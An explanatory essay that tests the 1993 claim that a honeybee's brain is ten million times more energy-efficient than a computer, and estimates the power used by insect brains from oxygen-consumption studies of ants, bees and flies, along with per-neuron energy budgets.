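# The energy efficiency of insect brains and digital computers, and the hardware needed for animal-level cognition

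## The claim that a bee's brain is ten million times more efficient than a computer

A honeybee's brain is smaller than a cubic millimetre, yet it lets the bee fly, find its way home over several kilometres, learn which flowers offer food and tell its nestmates where they are. Engineers and neuroscientists have compared it with digital computers since at least the early 1990s, usually to show how much electronics could still improve. A much-repeated version of the comparison comes from *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993), by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland. They wrote that a bee's brain dissipates less than 10 microwatts and performs, on "a rough and conservative estimate", about 10 teraflops, a thousand times the speed of the fastest computers of the day. They estimated that it was about seven orders of magnitude, or ten million times,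 more energy-efficient than the most efficient computer manufactured by then.

Their purpose was practical. The chapter opens with imaginary farm robots that pick ripe tomatoes and leave the green ones. It argues that engineers should be able to build a small, cheap, energy-efficient and self-reliant computer, because nature has already built one in the bee.

A bee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with the 100 billion that Sejnowski and Churchland give for a human brain. They put the bee brain's volume at "a few cubic millimeters", which is too high; *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) gives less than one. Brain tissue is about as dense as water, so a bee's brain weighs at most a milligram. This density of neurons is high but not extraordinary for an insect. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) reports about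 2 million cells per milligram in a sweat bee and 400,000 in a desert harvester ant. The number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, is less certain. A blog post by Lemire (2017) gives about a billion, or a thousand per neuron, which is best treated as a rough guess.

Giurfa recounts experiments in which bees learned to sort images into categories and to apply rules such as "same", "different" and "above", including to stimuli they had never met. These results contradict Karl von Frisch, who deciphered the bees' dance and thought their brain "not made for thinking". Researchers train a free-flying bee by rewarding it with sugar water at one visual pattern and not at another, or they harness a bee and pair an odour with sugar until the odour alone makes it extend its tongue. Bees can also carry a rule from one sense to another and solve a problem called negative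 patterning, in which two odours each earn a reward alone but not together, so a bee cannot succeed by adding up what it knows about each odour. Some experiments suggest that bees can do rudimentary arithmetic and grasp the concept of zero.

### Power, operations and energy per operation

Power is energy used per second, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, and a microwatt is a millionth of a watt. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Ten gigaflops is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and ten teraflops is 10¹³ FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so seven orders of magnitude is a factor of ten million.

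One identity connects these quantities:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

The efficiency gap between a brain and a computer is the ratio of their operations per joule. A microprocessor in 1990, for example, did about 10 million operations a second on about 1 watt, so each operation used about 10⁻⁷ J, which is about 10⁷ operations per joule.

The identity has two factors on its right-hand side, and a difference in power can come from either. If a brain does a job on a ten-millionth of the power that a computer needs, each of its operations may use ten million times less energy. Or each operation may use as much energy as the computer's, and the brain may need ten million times fewer of them. Any combination of the two reductions that multiplies to ten million would give the same difference in power.

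Brains pose a further difficulty because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. Estimating a bee brain's FLOP/s therefore requires deciding which events in the brain count as operations and how many FLOP each is worth.

### Emulating a bee and matching a bee

The number of operations a computer needs to equal a bee depends on what "equal" means. It can mean emulation, which is reproducing the brain's behaviour by simulating its neurons and their connections, or task matching, which is performing as well as the bee on some task by any method.

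The number of operations needed to emulate a brain depends on its anatomy and, very heavily, on the level of detail. Sejnowski and Churchland describe the most faithful kind of emulation, in which the computer follows the flow of ions across a neuron's membrane. Simulating one millisecond of a single neuron's activity this way requires solving thousands of coupled differential equations, with time steps as short as the fastest process among them, and took a powerful workstation of their day minutes. At one minute per millisecond, the simulation runs 60,000 times slower than the neuron, so simulating a million neurons in real time would take 60 billion workstations. Simpler models of the neuron need far less computation. Robohub's *'Green Brain' aims to build robot bees* (2012) reported that the artificial honeybee brain planned by researchers at Sheffield and Sussex would cover mainly sight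 and smell.

Sejnowski and Churchland recommended building neuron-like circuits directly in silicon instead of simulating them. Their main example was a silicon retina by Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology. The one-square-centimetre chip smoothed an image, sharpened its contrast and processed motion using about a milliwatt. They thought a special-purpose digital equivalent would be the size of a washing machine. Even so, a milliwatt is a hundred times the power they estimated for a bee's entire brain.

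Matching a program to a brain on the same task doesn't establish how many operations the brain performs, because the program may need fewer or more. Eleni Shor compared bees with machine-learning models on few-shot image classification, which means sorting images into new categories after seeing a few examples, and found both performance and computation roughly comparable. That result depends on an estimate of the bee brain's computation, so it has the same conversion problem.

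In 2011, according to iTnews' *New hardware to enable a computational brain*, Sejnowski compared the honeybee with Tianhe-1A, a Chinese supercomputer that did 2.57 quadrillion calculations a second on four megawatts. He remarked that the machine could not see as well as the bee. Yet its speed was about 250 times the ten teraflops that he and Churchland had estimated for a bee in 1993. If that estimate was anywhere near right, Tianhe-1A was more than fast enough to see as well as a bee but lacked the software to do it.

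### The 1993 figures against each other

The claim's figures for power, speed and efficiency advantage depend on one another, so they can be checked. Ten teraflops on 10 microwatts is 10¹³ operations per second divided by 10⁻⁵ joules per second, or 10¹⁸ operations per joule. Since the chapter puts the power at *less* than 10 microwatts, this is a minimum.

A good contemporary source for the computer's efficiency is Mead's 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*. Its figures for a typical microprocessor, used above, come to 10⁷ operations per joule. The bee's advantage would then be a factor of 10¹¹ rather than the claimed 10⁷. Mead added that a whole computer, including its memory, wiring and power supply, used about 10⁻⁵ J per operation, a hundred times more than the chip alone, which would raise the bee's advantage to 10¹³.

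If a bee's brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per joule and is only ten million times more efficient than a computer, the best computer of 1993 must have performed 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate, a ten-gigaflop supercomputer would have run on a tenth of a watt. At Mead's rate for a bare chip, it would have needed a kilowatt, and at his rate for a complete machine, 100 kilowatts.

At least one of the numbers must therefore change by a factor of about ten thousand. With Mead's microprocessor as the baseline, if the seven orders of magnitude and the 10 microwatts are right, the bee's brain performs a billion operations a second rather than ten trillion. The brain would instead have to draw a tenth of a watt if the seven orders of magnitude and the ten teraflops are right.

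The figure of ten teraflops looks like the weakest of the three. Spread over a billion synapses, it comes to 10,000 operations per synapse per second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to produce a spike, the brief electrical pulse it uses to signal, so it can send at most a few hundred per second. Most of the 10,000 operations must therefore be something other than the arrival of a spike. *Bee Versus Computer* (1995), an article that retold the claim in the Jehovah's Witnesses magazine *Awake!*, describes the figure as a count of "all the electrical and chemical events" in the brain. If that description is accurate, the estimate compares events inside a neuron with whole arithmetic operations in a computer, which favors the bee.

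### Where the seven orders of magnitude may come from

Mead's own comparison, which was for the human brain, contains a factor of ten million. He assumed that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses and that a nerve pulse reaches each one about ten times a second. Counting every arrival as one operation gave 10¹⁶ operations a second. The brain runs on a few watts, so each operation uses about 10⁻¹⁶ J, which makes the brain a billion times more efficient than the microprocessor of 1990. Mead expected chips to improve by another factor of 100 before they reached fundamental limits, which would bring them to about 10⁻⁹ J per operation. The brain would still be ten million times more efficient, and a digital machine that matched its speed would draw 10 megawatts.

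Mead attributed the difference to how chips wired and used their transistors rather than to the transistors themselves. Switching one transistor took a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. He attributed a factor of about 100 to wiring, because most of the energy went into charging the wires between transistors, and a factor of about 10,000 to the number of transistors a chip switched to complete one operation. He argued that a neuron gets a comparable result directly from the physics of its membrane, and that analog circuits could do the same. He was proposing to lower the energy per operation by replacing digital operations with analog ones.

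A second candidate is a table by the chip designer Federico Faggin in Sejnowski and Churchland's own chapter. It rates technologies by how many neural-network connections they can update per second per watt. For 1991, the table gives 0.1 million for conventional digital computers and 500 million for dedicated digital chips. It puts the human brain at about 10¹⁰ million, or 10¹⁶ per joule, the same as Mead's estimate. The brain's figure is therefore 20 million times that of the dedicated digital chips, a little over seven orders of magnitude.

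| Brain | Machine | Brain, operations per joule | Machine, operations per joule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee, 1993 figures | Whole computer, 1990 (Mead) | 10¹⁸ | 10⁵ | 10¹³ |
| Bee, 1993 figures | Microprocessor, 1990 (Mead) | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| Human | Microprocessor, 1990 (Mead) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Human | Best digital technology foreseen (Mead) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |
| Human | Conventional digital, 1991 (Faggin) | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
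| Human | Dedicated digital chip, 1991 (Faggin) | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ |

More simply, the factor of ten million may be the ratio of a computer's power consumption to that of a bee's brain, regardless of how many operations each performs. Ten million times the brain's 10 microwatts is 100 watts, roughly what a desktop computer draws. Awake! made the same calculation with a 100-watt light bulb in place of the computer.

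Of these, Faggin's table fits the wording best. Sejnowski and Churchland wrote of the most efficient *manufactured* computer, which describes a dedicated chip from 1991 better than a technology that Mead had only predicted. But this is a guess, since the chapter does not show the calculation. If it is right, or if the figure came from Mead, then the ten million figure was originally about the human brain and was then applied to the bee.

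### The ten microwatts

Sejnowski and Churchland give no calculation or reference for the power figure either, and Mead's comparison is based on the few watts used by a human brain. The claim is slightly older than the chapter, which draws partly on "Silicon Brains", Sejnowski and Churchland's October 1992 article in the computer magazine *Byte*. Awake! quotes *Byte* for both the 10 microwatts and the seven orders of magnitude, in nearly the same words as the chapter. A few lines later, Awake! says that the most efficient computers use "hundreds of millions of times more energy" than the bee, which is at least ten times the ratio it quotes from *Byte*.

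The 10-microwatt figure is still in circulation. TechSpot's *Small brains, big compute*, about a project that aims to put the bee's sense of direction on a chip, reports that the insect navigates, corrects its flight and finds food on roughly that much power. The project's coordinator, Anders Mikkelsen of Lund University, is more cautious. In a European Commission article, he says that a bee's brain uses less than a hundredth of a watt, while a lightweight chip uses more than 7 watts. A hundredth of a watt is 10,000 microwatts, a thousand times the 1993 upper bound. Both bounds can be true, but compared with a 7-watt chip, the bee's brain uses at least 700 times less power by Mikkelsen's figure and at least 700,000 times less by the older one. Neither ratio accounts for how many operations the chip or the brain performs. Narrowing the range requires measuring how much energy insect brain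 tissue consumes.

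## How much power an insect brain uses

Researchers measure an insect brain's power use by removing the brain, keeping it alive in a nutrient solution and recording how fast it consumes oxygen, but few have done this. Coto and Traniello (2022), in *Social Brain Energetics*, note that direct measurements of brain metabolism are scarce and that the common view of the brain as an organ that uses a lot of energy comes from studies of humans and mice.

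### From oxygen to watts

Brain cells get most of their energy by burning sugars and fats with oxygen. Burning either fuel releases about 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so researchers can work out a brain's power use from its oxygen consumption without knowing the exact mix of fuels.

Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, used this method on ants. They anaesthetised each ant on ice, cut off its head, lifted the brain out whole under a microscope and put it in a small well of solution containing glucose. An instrument mixed oxygen into the well and then recorded how quickly the oxygen level fell. It gives the rate in picomoles per minute, a picomole being a millionth of a millionth of a mole. A mole of gas fills about 22,400 millilitres under standard conditions, and Perl and colleagues assumed 20.4 joules per millilitre of oxygen.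 The conversion is therefore:

1 picomole per second = 10⁻¹² mol/s × 22,400 ml/mol × 20.4 J/ml ≈ 0.46 microwatts

Nearly all the energy an insect brain uses ends up as heat, as does the electricity a chip draws, so comparing the two in watts is fair.

### Harvester-ant brains

Perl and colleagues measured how much oxygen ant brains used at 32 °C. The brains came from workers of 11 species of *Pogonomyrmex*, a genus of seed-harvesting ants. In each run, the instrument took 12 readings over about an hour. The team averaged the last three readings and excluded any brain whose oxygen use had not settled.

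The largest brain, that of *P. rugosus*, weighs 0.229 milligrams, about twice as much as the 0.114-milligram brain of *P. occidentalis*. But it used slightly less power, 1.64 microwatts compared with 1.76. Its mass-specific metabolic rate, the power used per unit mass of tissue, was therefore about 7 microwatts per milligram, compared with 15 for *P. occidentalis*.

The same pattern held across the genus. Total brain power rose with brain mass up to about 0.15 milligrams and then dipped slightly, while power per milligram fell as the ants got bigger. Perl and colleagues reported a tenfold difference in power per milligram between the smallest-bodied and largest-bodied species. The straight line they fitted to the data is less steep than that difference suggests. It starts at about 27 microwatts per milligram for an ant of negligible mass, which is less than four times the rate in *P. rugosus*.

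They suggest several reasons for the trend. Small harvester ants forage, navigate, build and defend the nest just as large ones do, so each milligram of a small brain may have to do more signalling. Very small insects also tend to keep their axons, the fibres that carry spikes, and reduce supporting cells instead, which would leave more of the tissue doing energy-intensive work. The more recently evolved species had lower rates, which suggests that natural selection has made their brains more energy-efficient.

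Perl and colleagues also measured how much energy whole ants used at rest by recording the carbon dioxide they gave off while sitting still in a dark tube. The brain's share was 38% in *P. huachucanus*, 29% in two other small species and 6% in *P. rugosus*. These shares are estimates, because the brains and the resting ants were different individuals. For comparison, most vertebrate brains account for 2–8% of the body's resting oxygen use, the human brain for 20% and the brain of the electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* for about 60%, according to *Brain and body oxygen requirements of Gnathonemus petersii* (1996).

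Removing a brain from an insect may change how much energy the brain uses. Perl and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the nerves to the sense organs and muscles probably makes ions rush across the membranes of the damaged cells, which temporarily raises energy use and can kill the cells. They think the effect is small because the cut neurons are a tiny fraction of the total and oxygen use usually held steady for the whole hour. They also cite work on fish in which isolated tissue showed the same scaling with body size as the living animal. This evidence supports comparisons between species well, but it is weaker support for the absolute power in microwatts. If dissection silenced half the activity in every brain, the readings would be just as steady and the ranking of species would not change.

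Oxygen supply is another possible source of error, especially for large brains. In a living insect, air-filled tubes called tracheae carry oxygen deep into the tissue, but an excised brain may have to absorb much of its oxygen through its surface. With textbook values for oxygen diffusion, a ball of tissue respiring at the rate of *P. rugosus* begins to run short of oxygen at its centre once its radius passes roughly 0.35–0.4 millimetres. A spherical 0.229-milligram brain would have a radius of 0.38 millimetres. Real brains are flatter, so oxygen reaches their centres more easily, and stirring the solution keeps the surface supplied. Even so, part of the levelling-off in large ant brains could come from the method.

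### From an ant to a honeybee

A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, so at the ants' rates it would use 7 to 15 microwatts. This is close to the upper limit of 10 microwatts that Sejnowski and Churchland gave in 1993.

The estimate assumes that bee brain tissue uses as much power per milligram as ant brain tissue, but the ant data give reason to doubt this. If brain tissue uses less power per milligram in larger insects, the bee's figure should be lower. How much lower is hard to tell, because the line fitted to the ants falls to zero at a body mass of 31 milligrams, and a honeybee weighs 100 to 200 milligrams, according to TechSpot. Assuming instead that a brain's total power stays flat above a brain mass of 0.15 milligrams, as it roughly did among the ants, gives the bee only about 1.6 microwatts, which seems too low for a brain with so many more neurons. A *P. rugosus* brain holds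 about 90,000 cells, at the density of 400,000 cells per milligram that Stolte reported for a desert harvester ant, while a bee's brain has a million neurons.

Scaling by cell count instead of mass raises the estimate. The same cell density implies about 18 picowatts (millionths of a microwatt) per cell in *P. rugosus* and 39 in *P. occidentalis*, so a million cells would use 18 to 39 microwatts. These figures are only rough because they apply one ant's cell density to two species and treat every cell as a neuron.

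Mammals show a much gentler decline with size. *Ratio of central nervous system to body metabolism in vertebrates* gives an equation fitted to the brains of rats, cats, dogs, rhesus monkeys and humans, in which the rate per gram falls with the 0.13 power of brain mass. If insects followed the same rule, going from a 0.229-milligram brain to a 1-milligram brain would lower the rate per milligram by only about 17%, and the bee's brain would use 6 microwatts, based on the *P. rugosus* figure. The equation also gives about 9.5 microwatts per milligram for a human brain, which is inside the ants' range. Since human and ant brains use about the same power per milligram, it would be surprising if a bee's were very different. The equation is less useful for predicting the bee's power use directly, because a 1-milligram brain, for which it gives about 60 microwatts, is some 2,000 times smaller than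 a rat's, the smallest in the set.

### Measurements on bee brains

Two groups have measured oxygen use in the brains of bees, though neither was trying to find the brain's power in watts.

In *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes in honeybees*, Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024) tested how well 51 honeybees learned to tell two odours apart and then to reverse the rule, before dissecting their brains. They measured each brain's oxygen use at 37 °C in several stages. The intact brain's oxygen use, called basal respiration, reflects how much energy its cells need at the time. They then added digitonin, a chemical that makes holes in the cells' outer membranes but leaves intact the mitochondria, the structures that burn fuel. This let them supply the mitochondria directly with fuel and ADP, the discharged form of the molecule that carries energy around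 the cell.

In an intact cell, ADP builds up only as fast as the cell uses energy, so demand limits how fast the mitochondria work. When a researcher supplies plenty of ADP and fuel, the mitochondria work at their maximum rate, and the reading shows how much energy the tissue *could* produce. Tait and colleagues used this maximum in their analysis. It should not be converted into watts and treated as the brain's actual power consumption.

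In their results, bees with larger brains had lower maximum respiration per milligram of brain, so the trend among ant species also appears among individual honeybees. Part of this trend may be an artefact, because overestimating a brain's weight also makes its respiration per milligram look too low. The bees with larger brains learned the first rule well relative to the reversed one, so a lower rate per milligram was not associated with worse learning in general.

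In *Acute Imidacloprid Exposure Alters Mitochondrial Function in Bumblebee Flight Muscle and Brain*, Sargent, Ebanks and colleagues (2021) measured respiration in the brains of seven bumblebees that had not been exposed to the insecticide. They ground up each brain and measured it at 35 °C, close to the temperature of a bumblebee's head in flight. Routine respiration averaged 2.75, the leak rate (what the mitochondria consume when they can't make usable energy) 1.62, and the maximum 3.11. Their table does not give a unit. If it is the usual one for this instrument, picomoles per second per milligram, then routine respiration is about 1.3 microwatts per milligram and the maximum about 1.4.

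That is a fifth or less of the rate in *P. rugosus*, probably mainly because the brains were ground up, which left no intact neurons to fire or pump ions. Sargent and colleagues also list no added fuel of the kind that Tait and colleagues supplied, and their bees varied widely, with a standard error of more than a fifth of the mean. The figure is best treated as a low outlier.

Manfred Kern published earlier measurements of insect brains in 1985. Coto and Traniello cite them, along with data on vertebrates, as evidence against the idea that brains generally take a disproportionate share of an animal's energy. The brain's energy use can also vary within a species. In *Age affects the metabolic rate of insect brain*, Kern and Gerhard Wegener found that oxygen uptake in the brains of female blowflies rises steadily with age and then drops sharply around the middle of life.

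### The fruit fly

Researchers have often measured oxygen use in the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which later sections compare with computer simulations, but hardly any of these measurements can be converted into watts. *Brain Size, Metabolism, and Social Evolution* (Coto and Traniello, 2021) cites recordings of metabolism in the intact brains of fly larvae. Laboratories also routinely make such recordings in adults, usually to study disease or sleep, which requires only relative values. *A neuron–glia lipid metabolic cycle couples daily sleep to mitochondrial homeostasis* divided each brain's oxygen use by its own baseline from before a drug was added. *α-synuclein impairs autophagosome maturation through abnormal actin stabilization* divided it by the amount of DNA in the sample. Both steps make brains easier to compare but remove the absolute rate.

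The power used by a fly's brain therefore has to be estimated from other insects. A fruit fly weighs about a milligram. The equation that Perl and colleagues fitted to their ants gives an ant of that mass a brain of about 0.04 milligrams, and their line for metabolic rate gives 26 microwatts per milligram. Multiplying the two gives about 1 microwatt for the fly's brain.

Estimating from the number of neurons gives a similar result. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, which would weigh 0.07 milligrams at the density Stolte reported for a sweat bee, 2 million cells per milligram. At 7 to 27 microwatts per milligram, they would use 0.5 to 1.9 microwatts. Flies usually live at about 25 °C, while the ant measurements were made at 32 °C. Metabolism roughly doubles with every 10 °C, so the lower temperature would reduce these figures by about 40%. About a microwatt is a reasonable estimate,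 though it depends entirely on fly brain tissue being like that of ants and bees.

### What a brain-only figure leaves out

*Discontinuous Gas Exchange in Insects* (Matthews and White, 2011) describes the insect nervous system as a chain of ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, running through the head, thorax and abdomen. The brain handles vision, smell, learning and memory, while the ganglia further back control walking, calling and mating with little or no input from the brain. Cockroaches and ants keep breathing after decapitation. A comparison between a bee's brain and a flying robot's computer should therefore include the ganglia in the bee's thorax and abdomen, because the robot's computer also has to control its limbs.

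The figure also excludes the eyes, because the light-sensitive cells of a compound eye lie outside the brain and the dissection cuts their connections. The closest equivalent in a robot is a camera's power consumption, which comparisons often leave out too. The energy used to deliver oxygen and fuel to the brain, a job similar to that of a chip's fan and power supply, is not included either. It is probably modest in an insect, since the tracheae bring air straight to the tissues and the animal needs no lungs or oxygen-carrying blood.

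A more serious omission is neural activity, because an excised brain receives no sights or smells and steers no movement. *Relationship between oxygen consumption and neuronal activity in a defined neural circuit* (Özugur, Kunz and Straka, 2020) showed in isolated tadpole brains that oxygen use follows the firing of neurons, so a bee's brain presumably uses more power in flight than in a dish. According to Matthews and White, light sleep lowers a brain's metabolic rate by 10–30%, and stopping almost all electrical activity lowers it by up to 60%. These figures come from mammals, but if they hold for insects, even an inactive brain would use at least 40% of the normal power, and correcting for inactivity would multiply the measured power by at most 2.5.

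The bumblebee data also suggest that a brain can increase its consumption only slightly. The maximum rate in the ground-up brains was 13% above the routine rate, whereas in flight muscle it was about seven times the routine rate. The brain seems to run at a steadier level than muscle, which has to cope with bursts of effort. Because grinding had already disrupted normal demand in both tissues, the contrast between them is more informative than the exact figures.

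### The hundredth of a watt

Mikkelsen's upper limit for a bee's brain, a hundredth of a watt (10,000 microwatts), is correct but generous. *The effects of ambient air pressure on oxygen consumption of resting and hovering honeybees* reports that resting honeybees use 12.3 millilitres of oxygen per gram per hour. For a 100-milligram bee this comes to about 7,000 microwatts for the whole body, so the brain must use less than Mikkelsen's limit when the bee is at rest.

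A hovering bee uses far more oxygen, 94.3 millilitres per gram per hour, which corresponds to about 53,000 microwatts. Nearly all of the increase goes to its flight muscles. The bee's whole body averages 530 microwatts per milligram, so a one-milligram brain that drew 10,000 microwatts would use almost 20 times as much power per milligram as the hovering bee.

Others have repeated this limit as if it were an estimate. Lund University's *How bee brains are shaping next-generation computer chips* applies it to navigation instead of the brain, saying that bees navigate on less than a hundredth of a watt. TechSpot gives the bee's consumption as "anywhere from 10 microwatts" to a hundredth of a watt, as though both ends were plausible values. The limit is tight enough for Mikkelsen's contrast with a 7-watt chip, but not for calculating energy per operation, because the result would differ by a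 factor of a thousand depending on whether the calculation used this limit or the usual 10 microwatts.

The whole-bee measurements raise the opposite doubt about the 10-microwatt figure, that it may be too low. Ten microwatts is only 0.14% of what the resting bee used, far below the ants' 6–38% or the 2–8% typical of vertebrates. Much of the gap must arise because "resting" honeybees can still use their flight muscles to warm themselves. The same study recorded just 3.0 millilitres per gram per hour, or 1,700 microwatts, in the half hour after hovering. If the brain took 2–8% of that, it would use 34 to 136 microwatts.

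Large insects may use a smaller share of their energy for their brains than small insects do. In *Reversible brain inactivation induces discontinuous gas exchange in cockroaches*, researchers cooled the brains of live cockroaches to 8 °C by pressing a cold probe against their heads. The insects' breathing pattern changed, but their overall metabolic rate did not fall significantly. If the brain had accounted for a third of that rate, as it does in the smallest ants, the drop should have been easy to see.

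### Best estimates for the bee and the fly

| Basis of the estimate | Honeybee brain, microwatts |
|---|---|
| Ground-up bumblebee brain, per milligram | 1.3 |
| Brain power flat above 0.15 mg, as in the ants | 1.6 |
| Ants' power per milligram | 7–15 |
| Ants' power per cell | 18–39 |
| Highest of the per-milligram figures, corrected for flight | 47 |
| 2–8% of a bee's oxygen use after flight | 34–136 |

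The table's estimate for flight starts from 15 microwatts per milligram, adds about a quarter for a head at 35 °C instead of 32 °C, and multiplies the result by 2.5, which assumes that the excised brain was completely silent. The excised brains were probably not silent, so the final figure of 47 microwatts per milligram is closer to an upper limit than to an expected value.

The two lowest estimates rely on damaged tissue and on a trend extrapolated far beyond the animals in which it was observed. The highest assumes that the brain uses a share of the body's energy that may not apply to bees. The best single estimate for a honeybee's brain is about 10 microwatts, though the true value could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 50 microwatts. The 1993 figure is therefore about right, but a bee's brain may well use more than 10 microwatts, especially in flight. For the fruit fly, the best estimate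 is about 1 microwatt, with a range at least as wide as 0.2 to 5 microwatts. Measuring the power use of intact, active honeybee brains in absolute units would narrow the bee's range considerably.

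## What neurons spend the energy on

A honeybee's brain converts fuel into heat at a rate of about 10 microwatts. Mitochondria in its neurons first use the fuel's energy to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when one of its phosphate bonds breaks. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the outer membrane, usually uses more of a neuron's ATP than anything else does. For every ATP molecule it breaks, the pump moves three sodium ions out of the cell and two potassium ions in.

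This pumping keeps sodium scarce and potassium plentiful inside the cell. It also helps hold the inside several tens of millivolts below the outside, a difference called the resting potential. Together, these differences store energy, like a charged battery. A neuron signals by opening pores in its membrane, called channels, and letting ions flow back through them. That flow needs no ATP, but the pump then uses one ATP to remove every three sodium ions that entered. Researchers can therefore estimate how much energy an electrical signal uses by counting sodium ions.

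In a spike, sodium flows into the neuron and raises the voltage, then potassium flows out and lowers it. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) gives three reasons why this uses so much energy. The voltage usually swings by more than 50 millivolts. The spike spreads over a large area of membrane, because axons are long and branched. And sodium is still entering when potassium starts to leave, so the two currents partly cancel and the pump has to return ions that had no net effect on the voltage.

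When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium enters the cell and causes vesicles, small packets of a chemical transmitter, to empty into the gap. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron, so ions flow there too. Cells then spend more ATP on removing the calcium, recovering the transmitter and refilling the vesicles. To refill a vesicle, a second kind of pump forces hydrogen ions into it, one per ATP, and the resulting imbalance drives the transmitter in (Niven and Laughlin, 2008, *Energy limitation as a selective pressure*).

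### Fixed and variable costs

A silent neuron still uses energy, because ions leak through its membrane and the pump has to move them back. Each spike and synaptic release uses additional energy. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated the split for rodents by multiplying the ATP needed for each part of the signalling process by how often it occurs. Spikes took 47% of the energy, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons 34%, the resting potential 13% and the recycling of glutamate 3%.

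Signaling in rodents uses 3.29 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second when every neuron fires four times a second, according to BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*. Sending each spike uses 384 million of these molecules, and its effects at synapses use another 328 million. Later work lowered the figure for sending a spike to between 110 and 150 million, according to *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, because mammalian spikes turned out to be more efficient than researchers had thought. If nothing else in the budget changes, the share used to send spikes drops from 47% to about a quarter.

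Even so, activity uses a lot of energy. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that one extra spike per second in every cortical neuron would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres per hour in 100 grams of grey matter. That is about 8 microwatts per milligram, nearly as much as a milligram of bee brain uses in total. A bee's brain has about nine times as many neurons per milligram as a rat's, so if each spike used as much energy as it does in a rodent, the bee's neurons could not sustain even one spike per second.

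The fixed share is larger in a fly's eye. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) found that a light-sensitive cell in total darkness still uses a fifth to a quarter of the energy it uses in full daylight. Neither split can be applied directly to the bee's brain, because insect brains rely mainly on acetylcholine instead of glutamate to excite neurons, and neurons that seldom fire use a larger share of their energy to stay ready to fire. The rodent budget also covers only signalling and leaves out housekeeping, such as making proteins. According to Matthews and White, a mammal's brain still uses energy when almost all its electrical activity stops, and housekeeping may account for part of that energy.

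### Energy per neuron

Using one picomole of oxygen per second provides 0.46 microwatts, so a bee's brain that draws 10 microwatts uses about 22 picomoles per second, or 1.3 × 10¹³ molecules. A cell makes very roughly 30 ATP from a molecule of glucose and uses six molecules of oxygen to burn it, so it makes about five ATP per oxygen molecule. The brain therefore makes about 7 × 10¹³ ATP per second, and each ATP takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J of fuel energy. Divided among a million neurons, this is about 70 million ATP per second, or 10 picowatts, for each neuron and its supporting cells.

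A human brain that runs on 20 watts and has 86 billion neurons uses about 230 picowatts per neuron, 23 times as much. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared glucose use with neuron counts in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. Brain mass varied more than 3,600-fold across the six species, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. The average was 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per minute, which is about 270 picowatts if the cells burn the glucose completely.

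If the mammalian rate applied to the bee, its million neurons would use 270 microwatts. They use far less because they are small. A milligram of bee brain uses about as much power as a milligram of human brain but holds nearly 18 times as many neurons, about a million compared with 57,000. Energy use also varies widely among neurons within mammalian brains. Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny. A cerebellar neuron uses about 40 picowatts, only four times as much as a bee neuron.

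| Cell | ATP per second | Power, picowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee neuron, whole-brain average | 7 × 10⁷ | 10 |
| Mammalian neuron, cerebellum | 3 × 10⁸ | 40 |
| Human neuron, whole-brain average | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 230 |
| Mammalian neuron, whole-brain average | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 270 |
| Mammalian neuron, cerebral cortex | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 700 |
| Blowfly photoreceptor in daylight | 7 × 10⁹ | 1,100 |

A small neuron may use less power but also do less, so low power per neuron does not by itself mean efficient computation. If the bee's brain has a billion synapses, as Lemire guesses, it uses about 10 femtowatts (thousandths of a picowatt) per synapse. A 20-watt human brain with 10¹⁵ synapses, Mead's figure, uses about 20 femtowatts per synapse. Both synapse counts are too rough to rank the two brains, but they provide no evidence that the bee's is much more efficient than ours.

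The blowfly photoreceptor in the table uses as much power as a hundred bee neurons. Ten thousand of these photoreceptors would use as much as a bee's entire brain, and a blowfly's eyes contain several times that many. Niven and Laughlin cite an estimate that the blowfly's retina accounts for about 8% of its resting metabolism. Brain-only figures for the power an insect spends on computing leave out the eyes, so they can omit more power than they include.

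Sengupta and colleagues modelled spikes in seven kinds of neuron, including the honeybee's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom bodies, which are paired centres for learning and memory. A spike in the Kenyon cell let in 186 nanocoulombs of sodium per square centimetre of membrane, three times the minimum needed to produce the voltage change. The most efficient mammalian neurons they modelled let in 65 to 76 nanocoulombs over the same area, close to the minimum, and the squid's giant axon let in 1,098. Insect spikes, at least in this cell, are therefore not especially efficient per unit area of membrane.

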